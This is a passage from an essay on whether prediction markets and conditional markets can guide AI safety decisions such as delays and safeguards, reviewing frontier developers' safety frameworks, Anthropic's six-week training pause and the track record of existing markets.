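Incident after release on time: 0.027 × 40% + 0.973 × 4% ≈ 5 cents

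In this example, a delay halves the risk for every model, but an official who compared the prices would conclude that delays nearly triple it. If the developer released all its models on time, 11% would cause an incident, and if it delayed them all, about 6% would. Both prices are accurate forecasts of what will happen, and nobody has manipulated them. They mislead because a delay reveals that the developer has seen something worrying, as OpenAI had before its pauses in August 2026.

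A second problem appears if the developer promises to take whichever option has the lower price. Suppose an incident after release trades at 10 cents and an incident after a delay at 20. A virologist knows that the delay price is right but that the true chance after release is 30%. If she buys until the release price reaches 30 cents, the developer will delay, the exchange will cancel her trades, and she will earn nothing for preventing a mistake. If she stops at 19 cents, the developer will release the model and her bet will stand. Under the market scoring rule with *b* at $5,000, she can then expect to make:

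5,000 × (0.30 × ln(0.19 ÷ 0.10) + 0.70 × ln(0.81 ÷ 0.90)) = $594

She earns money only if she leaves the price wrong and the developer makes the riskier choice.

Yiling Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 how to fix this. Traders have a sound incentive to tell the truth only if the decision-maker has some chance of taking every option, including ones the market rates badly, and the payoff on each option is divided by that chance. Suppose the developer follows the prices 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, with wins and losses in the unlikely case multiplied by 20. The virologist can now expect $768 if she moves the release price to 30 cents, but still only $594 if she stops at 19.

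The remedy is expensive. If the developer released the model by lottery and no incident followed, the virologist would lose about $25,000. If an incident did follow, she would win about $110,000, and the sponsor would have to be able to pay it. Reducing the chance of ignoring the market to 1% would increase the multipliers, and she could then lose about $126,000. The developer also has to be willing, one time in 20, to release a model that market prices indicate is more dangerous. No responsible board would agree to that for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. A board could agree to it for choices that are easy to reverse, such as which of two misuse filters to install first, or which of several similar models should get a slow laboratory study.

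The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that the confusion between prediction and cause is futarchy's fundamental flaw, and that letting the market make the decision doesn't fix it. A trader has to value each option as it will look if the market chooses it. Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to work perfectly or to leave a 25% chance of an incident, for an average risk of 12.5%, while the old safeguard leaves a 10% chance. The developer will choose on Friday, and the results of a test of the new safeguard will probably come out on Thursday. On Monday, a trader reasons that the developer will pick the new safeguard only if the test goes well, so a contract that pays out if an incident follows that choice is worth almost nothing. Monday's prices therefore make the new safeguard look much safer, although on Monday's evidence it is the riskier option.

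Hanson regards the flaw as minor because, he argues, a choice gives away information only if the people making it know something that the price doesn't yet reflect. His remedies include letting decision-makers and their advisers trade, making clear exactly when the decision will be made, and rejecting a small share of proposals at random. Other defenders of futarchy add that if the final price alone determines the choice, the choice can't reveal anything that isn't already in the price.

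Hanson's replies work well for the final price. By Friday the test is out or traders know that it isn't coming, so they can price the new safeguard properly. In the earlier example, if the developer's staff could trade, the prices for a dangerous model would be 40 cents without a delay and 20 cents with one. For an ordinary model they would be 4 and 2 cents, so a delay would look better in both cases. But safety teams need months of notice, and Hanson's replies help least with the early prices. His first remedy also conflicts with clause seven of the draft contract, which bars the developer's staff from trading, though it could work in a closed market inside the company.

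For most safety decisions, it seems better to split the question in two than to use a conditional market. A market or panel can forecast the score, which the decision doesn't change, and experiments or expert surveys can estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the harm at that score. The second estimate will be rough, but it avoids a flaw of conditional markets, which can make a delay look harmful when developers delay because they are already worried. Conditional markets have also attracted few users so far. Asterisk reports that when Metaculus explored them, the intended users didn't use the forecasts, and serious technical barriers put forecasters off.

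### Where current rules ask for forecasts

The largest developers' policies already depend on forecasts, though rarely on numerical ones. The clearest case is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each capability threshold to warn that a model may reach the full threshold before the next complete assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually involves stronger protections, but it may simply raise the alert level if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the full threshold. Alert thresholds can draw on expert assessments and "other sources of information", so Google could use a market price in one without rewriting its policy.

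Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. (If capabilities normally grow by a factor of nine in a year, double the pace means a factor of 81.) A forecast can therefore trigger the threshold before the progress happens. One firm consequence is that a risk report on a model that meets the threshold needs an outside reviewer if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic calls the safety goals in its published roadmap "not hard commitments", so triggering the threshold doesn't strictly oblige the company to meet those goals.

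An earlier version of the policy required better forecasts than Anthropic could make. Its evaluations were supposed to include a safety buffer, so that a model could be scaled up sixfold before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had used rough predictions instead, and warned that quantitative ones might become necessary later. A panel or a trend line could help to supply them. Anthropic has also acted ahead of a test result without publishing any probability. By April 2026 it had started its "moonshot" security projects, although two months earlier it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold that then applied.

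OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy, made one team responsible for forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, with recommendations to help the company plan ahead. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attached commitments to the High and Critical levels that apply once a model reaches the relevant level. OpenAI nevertheless tightened its safeguards on "preliminary evidence" about Astra, before confirming the rating. The company evidently has a threshold for acting that is below certainty, but it hasn't said what that threshold is.

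The European Union goes furthest in asking developers to forecast dates. In the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the first commitment listed by *AI Act Documents* is that developers of the most capable models will adopt a safety and security framework. The framework should include an estimate of when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce meeting at which the signatories discussed how to make such estimates, including by combining several companies' estimates into one for the whole industry. A combined forecast would let each company contribute what it knows without publishing its plans, but no date or probability in the forecast would oblige anyone to take a particular step.

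OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a trigger based on a measurement rather than anyone's opinion. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and developers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A market on an evaluation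 could take the second stage into account, but a loss limit is much harder to dispute.

### A forecast for a live decision

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it.

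The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The group also estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company doesn't use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

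| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), however, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a delay can make one company lose much of its lead while barely changing when the danger arrives. The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the stated purpose of the delay. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of the model, the delay would be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone the danger at all.

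Lifland's estimate came too late to affect the original decision but could still affect the next one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. If the effect is proportional, each extra week would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than half a day. A longer delay would then make sense if the security work needs more time, but a company that mainly wants to give the whole field more time should lengthen the waiting period.

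A market on this estimate could never be settled, because people will see when dangerous capabilities arrive but never when they would have arrived without the delay. The figures come from a model with wide uncertainty and are mainly useful for comparing several measures under the same assumptions. The estimated effect of the 14-day waiting period is about five times that of the delay, so their ranking would hold even if the model had a fairly large error.

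Amodei's essay also calls for laws that would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would make forecasts of evaluation results more valuable to developers, because a company that expects an official to stop its training run at a given score has a strong reason to find out early how likely that score is.

### Whether anyone acts on the price

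Organisations that set up their own markets have a discouraging record, even apart from the Pentagon's cancelled project and the corporate markets that managers closed or restricted. Asterisk lists Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts among those that have tried internal markets, and says that all the trials were small and only some were successful. Google did return to the idea, and the review's author built its current internal market in 2020, long after the one that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied.

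Public markets are much larger, but it is still hard to find decisions they changed. Asterisk sorted through about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found 6,797 that might be useful to someone other than the traders. The strongest case was for monitoring known risks such as wars, with 2,821 contracts and $3.8 billion in trading. During the 2026 war with Iran, energy traders and shipping companies had obvious uses for the odds, and newspapers quoted them widely. Yet Asterisk found no news story that started from a market. A danger had to be well known before enough people would bet on it, which suggests that a public market is unlikely to provide the first warning of a dangerous model.

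In other areas the markets were accurate but redundant. American interest rates accounted for 85% of the $1.25 billion traded on contracts that help readers interpret the news, and bond markets and professional economists already forecast those rates. Markets on AI evaluations could also be redundant if their prices merely follow a trend line.

The closest parallel to a market on dangerous capabilities may be a set of contracts that Kalshi opened in July 2021. Each week, traders could bet on specific numbers of COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as experts had long recommended. The contracts averaged about $8,000 in trading. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 by late December, and cases did exceed that number. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the prices, which is understandable given that miss.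 But an agency that had promised beforehand to use the forecasts might also have attracted better forecasters. The Sentinel essay observes that forecasters are unusually willing to work on questions they know will inform an important decision, and recommends that institutions announce the connection in advance.

The Asterisk article was written by someone with a stake in its verdict. He now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, and he expects people to get their probabilities from chatbots instead of markets. His evidence also can't show private use of market prices. A shipping company that reroutes a tanker because of a Polymarket price has no reason to tell anyone, and neither does a security team that starts work a month early because of one. He does give one example of a forecast that changed a decision. In February 2020, he read about COVID-19 on Metaculus and cancelled a trip that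 would have left him stranded. He had a ticket for a set date and clearly understood the consequences of being wrong.
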